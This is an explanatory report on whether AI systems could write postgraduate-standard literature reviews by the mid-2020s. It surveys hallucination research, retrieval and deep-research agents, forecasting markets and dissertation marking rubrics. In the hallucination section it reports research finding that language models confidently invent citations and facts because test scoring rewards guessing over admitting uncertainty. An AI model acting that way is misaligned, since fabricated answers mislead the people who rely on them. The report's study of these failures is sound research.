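# Whether AI systems could write postgraduate-level literature reviews by the mid-2020s: forecasts, evidence and what would count as success

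## What a literature review involves and how AI systems write one

To write a literature review, a researcher finds, assesses and connects the published work on a question. Researchers write one before most projects, journals publish them as standalone articles, and master's and doctoral students usually have to include one in their thesis. Since about 2022, people who build AI language models and people who forecast their progress have asked how soon such a system could write a review to postgraduate standard, meaning one good enough for the examiners of a master's or doctoral thesis. In this report, "by the mid-2020s" means by 31 December 2025 on a strict reading and by 31 December 2026 on a lenient one. As of October 2026, only the strict deadline has passed.

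Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) point out in *Writing literature reviews with AI* that reviews both give readers the background they need to understand new research and teach the writer the field through the reading they require. The question of whether AI can write reviews concerns only the text, so an AI system that wrote an excellent review for a student would meet the standard even if the student knew very little about the subject.

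The pressure to automate literature reviews comes largely from the number of papers published. According to figures that Lahlou and colleagues cite, ten large publishers put out about 3 million papers a year in total, and the number of publications grows by more than 5% annually.

### Narrative and systematic reviews

Before starting a systematic review, researchers write a protocol that sets out how they will search for studies, which ones they will include and how they will appraise them. Documenting explicit methods in advance reduces bias, according to *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), the opening chapter of the handbook of Cochrane, a worldwide network that produces systematic reviews for health care. The process is slow, often taking more than two years from the publication of the protocol to the full review.

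In a narrative review, the author chooses the sources and organises them into an argument without a fixed search protocol. For a systematic review, by contrast, reviewers should fix the criteria for including studies before they start, according to *Defining the criteria for including studies and how they will be grouped* (McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues, 2024), a later chapter of the same handbook. *Can Systematic Reviews Inform GMO Risk Assessment and Risk Management?*, a paper on evidence about genetically modified organisms, adds that narrative reviews tend to take broad questions, seldom report their method and are not always based on an extensive search. Systematic reviews take a focused question and aim to find as many relevant studies as possible.

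Medicine usually ranks systematic reviews above narrative ones. *SANRA*, which presents a scale for grading narrative reviews, concedes that their quality varies widely and that systematic reviews answer specific questions better, but expects good narrative reviews to remain important. *Time to challenge the spurious hierarchy of systematic over narrative reviews?* (Greenhalgh, Thorne and Malterud, 2018) rejects the ranking. It argues that a systematic review mainly summarises data on a narrow question, whereas a narrative review deepens understanding through interpretation and criticism.

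Most dissertations contain narrative reviews, as *Writing a Scientific Review Article* notes, so a forecast about postgraduate students is mainly about narrative reviews. AI systems are easier to test on systematic reviews, though, because a published systematic review records which studies its authors included and what data they took from each, and a tester can compare the system's output with that record. A narrative review has no single correct answer to mark against, since two competent authors could choose different sources and both write well.

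### Four tasks and five imaginary papers

A review of either kind involves four tasks: finding the work, interpreting each paper, synthesising across papers, and identifying what is missing. Lahlou and colleagues instead list six classic steps (formulating the problem, searching, screening, assessing quality, extracting data, and analysing and synthesising) and count the first five as information retrieval. The four-task division gives more weight to the work done after the papers are collected.

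Suppose a student asks whether teenagers do better at school when the school day starts later, and there are five papers on the question.

| Paper | Schools | Measure of success | Result after a later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 school, no comparison school | Teachers' grades | Rose |
| B | 12 schools, against 12 that kept their old hours | Teachers' grades | Rose, by about half as much as in A |
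| C | 40 schools, against 40 that kept their old hours | National exam scores | No change |
| D | 6 schools, whose pupils wore sleep trackers | National exam scores | No change, though pupils slept 35 minutes longer |
| E | 9 schools, no comparison school | National exam scores | Fell slightly |

*Finding the work.* Paper B uses the term "bell times", so a search for "start times" misses it. Without paper B, the only favourable evidence comes from a single school with nothing to compare it with, and a sensible student would set that evidence aside.

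In a study by Lahlou and colleagues, the choice of papers clearly steered the text of the review. The team gathered 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable and worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model Anthropic released in September 2025. Two of the researchers agreed on the 31 most relevant papers, Claude chose its own 31, and only 6 papers appeared on both lists. Claude then wrote a 1,500-word review from each list. The review based on its own selection was mainstream and politically neutral, while the one based on the researchers' selection was critical and attentive to power. Nobody had asked for either slant. This is one topic and one team, and the two researchers themselves agreed only modestly on which papers mattered, with a kappa of 0.31 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

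*Interpreting each paper.* In the year that the schools in paper E changed their hours, the exam board made the exam harder. Paper E mentions this in its methods section but not in its abstract. Anyone who reads only the abstract will count E as evidence that late starts do harm, although it provides almost no evidence either way. People make this mistake as well as AI systems, because reviewers do not read every paper in full. The researchers in the food-systems project used three levels of reading: the abstract and an AI summary alone; a skim of the introduction, methods and conclusion; and the complete text.

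*Synthesising across papers.* A weak student writes five accurate paragraphs, one for each paper, and concludes that the evidence is mixed. A better one notices that the studies of teachers' grades found a gain and the studies of exam scores found none. This could be because pupils on the later timetable miss fewer first lessons and teachers reward attendance, while nobody learns any more than before. Synthesis means finding ideas like this one, which none of the five papers contains, by reading the studies together instead of summarising them one by one.

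*Identifying what is missing.* No team measured both grades and exam scores in the same pupils, which would test the explanation. A sentence like this is often the most useful one in a thesis review because it justifies the student's own project. It is also the most vulnerable to earlier mistakes. If the search missed a sixth paper that made these measurements but used yet another name for "start times", the claim would be false.

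### Writing from memory

A language model is a program that computes the probability of each possible next word in a text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions closely match that writing. To produce text, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. A chatbot is a language model trained further to answer questions.

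A language model's knowledge of the scientific literature is spread through its internal numbers, not stored as a catalogue of papers. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. Because references have a very regular form, with surnames, a year, a title and a journal, a model can easily produce one in which every part is plausible but which matches no real paper. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) invented citations in 78% to 90% of cases when asked to cite recent literature without a search tool.

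Such plausible falsehoods are called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to the statistics of training. They compare producing valid statements with sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Producing is in a sense harder, because a model that produced only valid statements could also be used to sort them. They prove that, apart from some small correction terms, the share of errors in what a model generates is at least twice its error rate at sorting. Sorting fails where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, which can't be predicted from people's names. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should give false answers to at least 20% of questions about birthdays. The year and page numbers of a little-read paper are facts of much the same kind.

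That result applies to a model after its first, general training. Later training could in principle teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the usual tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank, so a guess can only help. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The chatbots used GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the last two released earlier that year, and none searched the web. All three confidently gave a title and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

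People who work with these systems disagree about how much of the problem remains. Lahlou and colleagues describe hallucination as mostly an early fault that is gradually going away. The research institute Ai2, which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, writes in *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems still often cite irrelevant work or invent sources. They may disagree partly because they have different setups in mind, since a model that answers from memory behaves very differently from the same model with a search tool.

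### Searching before writing

A retrieval agent is a language model that searches a collection of papers and answers from what it finds. A search program picks out passages that seem relevant, and the software gives them to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and cites a source for each claim. OpenScholar works this way with a collection of 45 million open-access papers.

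A system that takes its papers from a real collection cites papers that exist. They can be newer than the model's training text, and a reader can trace each citation to its source passage. Asai and colleagues report that OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

Retrieval still leaves plenty of room for error. A cited paper may be real but not support the claim attached to it, and Asai and colleagues observe that systems that search once and write once tend to produce unsupported claims and incomplete answers. The collection of sources may also be incomplete. Lahlou and colleagues note that AI-written reviews rely on what is accessible online, which tends to exclude books, older work and paywalled papers, including much of a field's founding literature. A model may also not use all the sources it is given. The review that Claude wrote from the researchers'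 31 papers left out eleven of them.

*Nature* published the OpenScholar study in 2026, and a Nature Asia press release (2026) reports the researchers' view that systems built on language models cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature. But the first version of the paper appeared in November 2024, and the systems in it date from that year. A reader who assumed they dated from 2026 would misjudge what AI could do at either deadline.

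Two further developments separate OpenScholar's generation from the products in use by the strict deadline. One is the reasoning model, a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before answering. *From Web Search towards Agentic Deep Research* (2025) argues that this helps research mainly by improving decisions about when to search, how to phrase the query and how to interpret the results. In the school example, a simple retrieval agent would search for "start times" and write up whatever it found. A reasoning model could pick out the phrase "bell times" from a footnote to paper C, search for that, and find paper B.

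The other is the deep-research agent, which searches and reads for minutes or hours before writing a long report with citations. It usually has a reasoning model at its core. Google released one in December 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025. *SearchArt* (2026) describes OpenAI's product as a reasoning model combined with many rounds of web exploration, and Google's as a system that draws up a research plan the user can refine along the way. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating the report. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), another survey, emphasizes adaptive planning and repeated use of tools for open-ended tasks.

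An AI system that writes literature reviews can be quite simple. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with three possible actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. It repeats the first two until it has a pool of evidence, then writes a report from the question and the pool. The paper identifies the main difficulty as reconciling sources with one another rather than looking up scattered facts, and it requires a good report to be grounded in the evidence, consistent across sources and complete. A report on school hours could easily be grounded but inconsistent. It might correctly cite papers A and B to state that later starts raise attainment, then correctly cite C and D on another page to state that they make no difference.

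*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) distinguishes deep-research tools from "deep search" tools, which also search repeatedly but return a short answer. Using academic survey writing as its test case, it compares reports produced by the deep-research tools of ChatGPT and Gemini with three published surveys of language technology, one each for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Kenya.

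## What forecasters predicted

No published forecast seems to give a date by which AI would write literature reviews of postgraduate standard. Bolanos and colleagues came closest. In work published by November 2025, they suggested that AI research assistants could generate comprehensive literature reviews before the end of the decade. That deadline is years later than the mid-2020s, and a comprehensive review may still not be good enough for a thesis. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, but these cover AI's share of American electricity use and the share of work hours in which people use AI, which the panel expected to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030.

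Judging the claim about literature reviews requires looking at forecasts of related tasks and asking how much success at each would show about AI systems' ability to write reviews. The resolution rule, the stated procedure for declaring a forecast right or wrong, matters as much as the wording, because it can make the test much easier or harder than the forecast's title suggests.

### Elicit's makers in 2022

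Some of the earliest expectations came from Ought, an American research lab that made Elicit, a research assistant that used OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in June 2020) to find and summarise papers. Byun and Stuhlmüller, both of Ought, described Elicit in an essay for the OECD, with observations dated to early 2022. They wrote that language models were far from automating research, and sketched what such models might do over the next ten years, to about 2032.

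They based their optimism on scaling. Models had made steadily fewer prediction errors as developers added computing power, data and parameters, and they expected this trend to continue. They imagined a researcher with a laboratory of AI assistants. Some would do the work an intern does now, such as extracting references. Others would bring more expertise than the researcher has, for example by combining the rules of thumb that many experts use to judge whether a finding is trustworthy and applying them to every paper. The researcher would oversee the work and could step in at any stage.

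This forecast is hard to score because it gives no probability or resolution rule and mostly describes what "may", "might" or "could" happen. The essay also describes a worse possible outcome, in which models speed up writing but stay poor at weighing arguments and evidence, and academics under pressure to publish could use them to produce weak papers. For literature reviews, that would mean fluent text that an examiner would reject for its poor interpretation and synthesis.

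Ought's 2022 plans gave no date by which AI would write postgraduate-level literature reviews. In Elicit, "literature review" meant a list of papers with short answers extracted from them, and the researcher still wrote the review. The workflow chained together about ten subtasks, such as searching, ranking papers and summarising abstracts, and roughly a tenth of its output still misrepresented the source. Ought planned to work next on reading individual papers in depth, and from late 2022 to let users build workflows other than reviews of empirical questions.

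### Richard Ngo's list for the end of 2025

In 2023 Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, listed things he thought neural networks, the type of program that includes language models, would more likely than not be able to do by the end of 2025, which is also the strict deadline. He expected them to do better than most peer reviewers, write publishable books of 50,000 words, and design, code and distribute whole apps. He expected the best humans to remain better at writing novels, making scientific breakthroughs and sticking to a plan over several days. Literature reviews appear on neither list. Writing one would require some of the abilities he expected machines to have, such as producing long publishable text and reading papers critically, and possibly some he expected them to lack.

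The list came with a way of ranking AI systems by time, which Ngo called "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A system is a t-AGI if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has only time t for a task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or writing short articles. Ngo's examples for a one-day AGI included reviewing scientific papers and summarising books, and those for a one-month AGI included becoming proficient in a new field. A student writing a thesis review does both kinds of work, summarising and criticising many papers, each in a day or less, while becoming proficient in a field.

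In 2023, Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs. He therefore expected roughly a one-hour AGI by the end of 2025, but he also expected it to outdo most people at peer review, which he had classed as a day's work. These predictions are compatible because the ranking is about most tasks, and a system can be well ahead on a few. For the same reason, the ranking alone isn't enough to predict when AI will write a good literature review. Ngo's own predictions were mostly for about two years ahead, but he extended them to two and three-quarters years because other people would apply different standards.

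Jacob Pfau, an AI researcher, turned the peer-review prediction into a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money and the market price serves as a probability. The question, *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, stood at 73% in August 2025.

To resolve the market, Pfau would ask Ngo two questions in January 2026, both comparing the AI with the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. He would ask whether readers who didn't know which review was which would prefer the AI's, and whether the AI was better at spotting important errors. If Ngo answered yes to only one, the market would resolve at 50%, and if he declined to answer, Pfau would use his own estimate. A price from August 2025 is too early to show what Ngo answered or how Pfau settled the market.

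One trader objected that a reviewer who never finds an egregious technical flaw will look fine nearly all the time, because most papers, even bad ones, don't have one. The trader compared such a reviewer to an airport scanner that always reports "no bomb", which is right about almost every bag but useless. Pfau agreed that whether a reviewer could catch these rare flaws was probably the more important question, but said that he and Ngo had asked about ordinary reviewers on ordinary papers. He had glanced through reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024 and thought that more than 10% made no substantial comment on the paper. The human standard in this market was therefore low, and several traders bet on "yes" for that reason.

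### Did AI become better than most peer reviewers?

In 2026 Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard published a comparison of human and AI reviews of academic papers. King's institute runs rapidPeer, which pays academics to review colleagues' drafts before they go to a journal. According to Times Higher Education, the two took 134 human reviews of 124 papers submitted between 2019 and 2026 and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a matching review for each. Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then compared each pair and preferred the AI review every time. Three former editors of leading journals ranked ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 verdicts if each editor judged all ten. The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and use of sources.

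King had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, so the result went against his institute's interests. The human reviewers were also paid to do a good job, which should make them harder to beat than the median ICLR reviewer. But the study has not passed peer review, and its human check covers only ten pairs.

Musgrave, an academic who also reviews for journals, found a more serious weakness. Neither the editors nor GPT-5.5 saw the papers under review. They could tell which review was better organised, more specific and more thorough, but not which one was right about the paper. A confident criticism of a mistake that the authors never made would have counted in a review's favour. Musgrave also points out that language models tend to prefer text written by language models, and that King and Worthington included no test to separate this from a preference for substance. The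 judges scored against rapidPeer's criteria, too, while a good human referee often ignores most of a checklist and concentrates on the one or two problems that decide the paper's fate. (Musgrave drew some of these points from a review of the study that he had Claude Opus 5.5 write. He found it pointed and mostly agreed with it.)

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists compared AI and human referee reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, judging both the individual criticisms and the whole reports. They found OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as the lowest-rated human referee on 73.4% of papers and the top-rated one on 48.6%. The figure for a middle-rated referee presumably lies between these. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so it just meets Ngo's deadline. The Harvard study's version of Claude Opus is unspecified,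 so we can't tell whether it does too.

Ngo's prediction probably came true if the measure is which report experts prefer, though only just before the deadline and with ties counted in the AI's favour. The evidence on accuracy is less clear, because the AI reviewers in the *Nature* study raised significant issues more often than even the best human referee, but more of their criticisms were incorrect. Ngo had suggested testing whether people find a known serious flaw more easily with an AI report or a human one, but neither study did that.

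Success at refereeing would be limited evidence of the ability to write literature reviews. A referee receives one finished paper and looks for faults in it, which mainly tests one of the four tasks in a literature review, interpreting a single paper. A referee may need to know of earlier work that the paper omits, but doesn't have to find every study on a question and rarely has to explain why forty studies disagree. In the school example, a good referee could have caught the problem with paper E's exam, but not the pattern across all five papers.

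Mistakes also matter more in a literature review than in a referee report. If a referee makes ten criticisms and three are wrong, the authors explain why and the editor moves on, so it can be worth raising many points even if more of them are wrong. A literature review fails if three in ten of its statements about the sources are wrong.

### Encyclopedia-worthy philosophy

Pfau ran a second market on Manifold, *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, which is closer to synthesis because it is about whether an AI can have a good new idea. The resolution rule requires much less than the title suggests, which is that the AI must write an entry for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Writing an entry would be an excellent test here, since the entries are expert surveys of what philosophers have written on a topic.

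Pfau planned to recruit three judges in late 2025, each with a philosophy degree or studying for one. Each judge would read summaries, under a page long, of three unfamiliar ideas from the encyclopedia and one original idea from an AI. They would then rank the four by how impressed they would be if a peer had come up with them. The market would resolve to "yes" if two of the three judges ranked the AI's idea third or better. Pfau could prompt or retrain the AI as he liked and pick its best ideas, as long as the prompts contained no ideas from the same subfield. To prevent him from choosing dull encyclopedia ideas, he accepted a trader's suggestion that the judges write the encyclopedia summaries for one another.

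An AI idea therefore passes with a judge unless it comes last. Suppose it has a chance p of beating a typical encyclopedia idea. If the three comparisons are independent, it loses all of them with chance (1−p)³, so the judge passes it with chance

q = 1 − (1−p)³.

If the judges are independent too, exactly two of them pass it with chance 3q²(1−q), and all three with chance q³. Added together, the chance of a "yes" is

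3q² − 2q³.

| Chance of beating one encyclopedia idea (p) | Chance of passing with one judge (q) | Chance that the market resolves "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 10% | 27% | 18% |
| 25% | 58% | 62% |
| 50% | 88% | 96% |

An AI that loses three comparisons out of four would thus usually pass the test. The chances are even when p is about 21%.

Pfau posted these formulas on the market's page to head off complaints from traders who hadn't noticed how noisy the procedure was. He guessed that models of about a "GPT-6.5" generation would match the encyclopedia and that the models of late 2025 would beat such a model a quarter of the time, which gave him about 60%. He thought that was an overestimate, but that the market's price at the time, 10%, was too low. In mid-December 2025 the price was 16%, down from the 26% that Manifold traders had given in November 2024. By the formula, a price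 of 16% implies a p of only about 9%. As with the peer-review market, the price predates the result.

The independence assumptions are wrong in several ways, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction. Each judge compares the same AI idea with three others. A poor idea will probably lose to all three, so losses occur together more often than the formula assumes. For example, if the AI's ideas were exactly as good and as variable as the encyclopedia's, each of the four ideas would be equally likely to come last, and the AI would pass with a judge 75% of the time. The formula, with p at 50%, gives 88%.

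The encyclopedia ideas also differ, and Pfau wanted some to be more interesting than others. This helps the AI, which only has to beat the dullest of the three. If its chances against them were 5%, 10% and 60%, rather than 25% each, the average would still be 25%, but its chance of passing with a judge would rise from 58% to 66%, and the chance of the market resolving to "yes" would rise from 62% to 73%.

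The judges are not independent either, since similar training may give them similar tastes. If all three always agreed, the chance of a "yes" would be q. That would lower the chance slightly, from 62% to 58%, when p is 25%, but raise it from 18% to 27% when p is 10%. The formula also leaves out originality. Pfau told traders that an AI which only produced ideas already in the literature would mean a "no".

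Even a definite "yes" would have been compatible with an AI whose ideas are usually worse than a typical encyclopedia idea, and the judges would not have checked any citations. Any forecast about literature reviews can be ambiguous in the same way, because "at postgraduate standard" could mean better than a typical student's review or just not the worst of four. A system might pass one of these tests several years before the other.

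### Questions about journals and autonomous research

In July 2022 Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, also asked when an AI-written paper would first be published in one of the top 50 journals in the Scimago ranking (*When will an AI-written paper first get published*, 2022). At one point its 23 forecasters had a median of 19 September 2028 and a lower quartile of 21 December 2025, so they gave about a one in four chance that it would happen by the strict deadline. A later reading, listed beside Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article* (2024), has almost the same median, 6 September 2028, but a later lower quartile, 1 April 2026.

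Some top-ranked journals publish mainly reviews, so an AI-written review might settle this question. But publication in one of the 50 leading journals is a far higher standard than a thesis requires, and only 23 people made forecasts.

Manifold's *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write* has a similar standard. It is about an original article in a prestigious philosophy journal, so a review wouldn't count. Traders put the probability at 45%.

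Only Manifold's *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?* mentions literature reviews in its resolution rule. Three judges are to examine the top 20 AI research papers published in December 2026. For each paper, they will decide whether the researchers mainly gave an AI agent a single high-level goal and the agent then carried out the whole project, from the literature review through the hypothesis and experiments to the code. Traders put the chance of a "yes" resolution at 11%. This is very weak evidence about AI's ability to write reviews, because an agent could write a superb one and then fail at the experiments, or the researchers might prefer to run the project themselves.

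### From software tasks to a month in the library

Another way to forecast is to extend a measured trend. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This horizon has grown exponentially. If a student needs a month for a literature review, one could extend the trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a month.

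METR has said that if the trend of the past six years continued to the end of the decade, AI systems could carry out month-long projects on their own. Taylor also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who in 2025 expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years or so, and to reach two weeks around the start of 2028. At that rate, counting two weeks as 80 working hours, the horizon would be about 4 hours at the end of 2025, 18 hours at the end of 2026 and a month (160 hours) in about June 2028. On this argument AI would miss both deadlines by a wide margin.

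Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a forecast for software time horizons made in mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March. But even this faster progress doesn't meet the strict deadline, and it may not meet the lenient one. Starting from 4 hours at the end of 2025, a horizon that doubles every four months would reach about 33 hours a year later. If it doubled every three months, it would reach about 66 hours, still a little more than one doubling short of a working month.

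These dates are unreliable, however, because METR's tasks are weak evidence about literature reviews. The tasks come mostly from software, where a program can often check whether the result works. No such check exists for a narrative review, so an AI system has less feedback for correcting its draft. This suggests that AI systems would be able to write reviews later than the trend implies. The trend's 50% success rate also suggests a later date, because it is too low a standard for postgraduate work.

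However, the time people take may greatly overstate how hard a review is for a machine, because much of a student's month goes on searching, fetching and reading, which a computer does in minutes. Byun and Stuhlmüller cite the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider, who tracked his own working time in 1957. About 85% of what he had considered thinking time went on getting into a position to think, and much more of it on obtaining information than on digesting it. If a student's 160 hours divided up in the same way, only 24 would be spent thinking. Greenblatt's line reaches 24 hours in early 2027, more than a year before it reaches a month. Licklider recorded only his own work, so 24 hours is not a reliable estimate, but it shows that the forecast can move by more than a year depending on which hours one counts.

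Ngo noted that projects that take people more than a year can nearly always be broken into parts that don't require understanding the whole project. Screening papers and extracting their results can be split up this way, and Elicit was built around the same idea. Synthesis is harder to split because a person or system has to consider all the papers at once, and a thesis may cover 150.

Experience so far also suggests that the task horizon is a poor guide to what an AI system can attempt. Greenblatt's line implies a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, when OpenAI released its deep-research agent, but most people would have needed far longer than that to write the agent's reports. Whether such reports were good enough has to be tested directly, and the task horizon adds little to those tests.

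### How forecasters did on 2025 in general

Because the evidence about reviews is indirect, it helps to know whether AI forecasters tend to be too optimistic. Epoch AI, a research organisation, worked with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project to score a survey in which 421 people predicted where AI would be by the end of 2025. The first half was about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

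| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

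These are good forecasts, considering that some of the scores doubled or tripled within the year. Two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high, so the forecasters were not generally too optimistic. They did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

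The 421 respondents were not typical. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior and recruited largely through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and reports that half thought machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents with short AI timelines did about as well on the survey's questions as those with long ones.

Taylor's collection makes forecasters look much worse. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 that she graded, one was correct and one partly correct, and most of the wrong ones overestimated AI. One was that AI would score 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but the best score was 37.2%. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The one fully correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, who said that no single system would solve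 more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet. Taylor warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Her own error was to expect, in 2023, that models would take longer than they did to solve a certain word puzzle.

The survey and the collection differ mainly in whose forecasts they include. Extreme forecasts have little effect on the median of the survey's 421 answers, but they make up the collection, which lists memorable statements. One person's confident claim that AI would write postgraduate reviews by 2025 would have belonged in Taylor's list, and her results are a reason to be wary of it.

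The survey is less useful for literature reviews than its accuracy suggests. Forecasters did best where they could extend a published series of scores, and Epoch AI suspects that they did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. In early 2025, anyone trying to predict the quality of AI-written reviews had no long-running series to extend and could not have known which of several standards the reviews would have to meet.

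## What would count as success

The claim that AI can write a postgraduate-level literature review could mean that its reviews would pass at master's level, that they are as good as a typical doctoral student's, or that peer-reviewed journals would accept them. A system might meet one of these standards but not the others, so anyone judging the claim has to choose a standard first.

| Bar | What testers would do | What would count as clearing it |
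|---|---|---|
| Master's pass | Have examiners mark AI reviews mixed in with master's students' reviews | The AI reviews pass about as often as the students' do |
| Doctoral parity | Have examiners compare AI reviews with doctoral students' reviews of the same topics | The AI reviews win about half of the decided comparisons, or more |
| Journal acceptance | Submit AI reviews to journals in the usual way | Journals accept them about as often as similar human submissions |

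British universities have a published standard for each degree. *The Frameworks for Higher Education Qualifications of UK Degree-Awarding Bodies* (2024), published by QAA, the agency that oversees academic standards, requires master's graduates to understand their field systematically, evaluate current research critically and develop critiques of its methods. A student who accurately summarised each of the five school-hours papers in a paragraph, but evaluated none of them, would not meet this standard.

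Under QAA's degree descriptors, doctoral students must create and interpret new knowledge of a quality that would satisfy peer review and merit publication. The descriptors cover whole degrees, and the publishable part of a doctorate is usually the student's own research, not the review that introduces it, so the review alone may not have to meet a journal's standard. QAA also uses the same wording for every subject and gives no marking scheme, so two examiners could both follow the descriptors and still disagree about a particular review.

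### Marking a dissertation's review

*Scholars Before Researchers* (Boote and Beile, 2005) gives a more specific standard of twelve criteria for the literature reviews in doctoral dissertations, adapted from a list by Christopher Hart, who wrote a guide to literature reviews.

| Category | What the student should do |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A. Justify which work the review includes and excludes |
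| Synthesis | B. Distinguish what researchers have done from what they still need to do; C. place the topic in the broader literature; D. place it in the history of the field; E. acquire and enhance the vocabulary; F. set out the important variables and phenomena; G. synthesise the literature and gain a new perspective on it |
| Methodology | H. Identify the field's main methods, with their advantages and disadvantages; I. relate its theories to its methods |
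| Significance | J. Explain the practical significance of the problem; K. explain its scholarly significance |
| Rhetoric | L. Write with a clear, coherent structure |

Markers score each criterion from 1 to 3, except H, where a student can score 4 by introducing new methods to deal with the weaknesses of the usual ones. On G, a review scores 1 if it accepts the literature at face value, 2 if it offers some critique, and 3 if it offers a new perspective.

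Boote and Beile applied this rubric to 12 dissertations that had earned doctorates at three American colleges of education in 2000. The average score per criterion was 2.09. The students did best on history, vocabulary and variables (2.33 each) and worst on justifying their choice of literature (1.08). They averaged 1.42 on G, the criterion closest to what examiners would call synthesis. If the markers gave whole-number scores, the published average and spread imply that one review scored 3, three scored 2 and eight scored 1, the score for taking the literature at face value.

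The weakest review averaged only 1.42 across all the criteria, and its author still got a doctorate. Boote and Beile suspect that most supervisors don't value the review much, and cite an earlier study in which faculty ranked it the least important of the standard chapters. Twelve dissertations from one field are a small sample, but they suggest that a typical doctoral student's review is much worse than the official descriptor implies.

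An AI system might thus reach doctoral parity without doing much synthesis. To score 3 on A, it would only need a good paragraph explaining how it chose its papers. If it then scored 2 on everything else, it would average 2.08, almost exactly the students' figure, without offering a new perspective. Testers should therefore report the score for G separately from the total.

The rubric also has a reliability problem. *Assessing the Quality of Doctoral Dissertation Literature Reviews in Instructional Technology* (Fitt, Walker and Leary, 2009) reports a trial of it on 27 dissertations from 2006 and 2007. Five markers, four of them doctoral students, practised on one dissertation and then worked in pairs on anonymised copies. Before the pairs discussed their scores, agreement was only 0.344, where 1 would be perfect. After discussion, the literature review chapters averaged 19.96 on a scale from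 12 to 37, or 1.66 per criterion.

That is well below 2.09, but it doesn't show that the second group of students was worse. Fitt and colleagues list the change of markers and the different way of choosing dissertations among the possible reasons for the gap. They also criticise the rubric, in which merely discussing a matter earns 2 on most criteria but 3 on vocabulary. If new markers gave an AI review an average of 2.2, that wouldn't show it had beaten the doctoral students' 2.09, because the same people have to mark both for the scores to be comparable.

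### Marking a journal's review

Three medical editors designed *SANRA* for narrative reviews submitted to journals. It has six items, and an editor gives each 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 12:

1. Explaining why the review is important
2. Stating its aims
3. Describing the literature search
4. Referencing
5. Scientific reasoning, including the level of the evidence
6. Presenting relevant outcome data

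The editors tried it on 30 consecutive narrative reviews submitted to a German medical journal in 2015, which averaged 6.0. The reliability of the three editors' average score was 0.77. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k markers is

r_k = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where r is the reliability of one marker. Working backwards from 0.77 gives about 0.53 for a single editor, so a test that relied on one examiner per review would be very noisy. If the 0.344 for the dissertation rubric describes a single marker, it would take eight markers to reach 0.8. The three editors had also written the scale they were using, and they acknowledge that other people might agree less.

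The journal accepted 17 of the 30 manuscripts. The accepted manuscripts had averaged 6.6 points at submission, and the rejected ones 5.1. The gap is small partly because editors also consider other things, such as whether the journal has covered the topic recently, and partly because authors revised their papers before the final decision. Acceptance is therefore a noisy measure of quality, and a single acceptance would show very little, particularly if nobody knew how many journals had already rejected the review.

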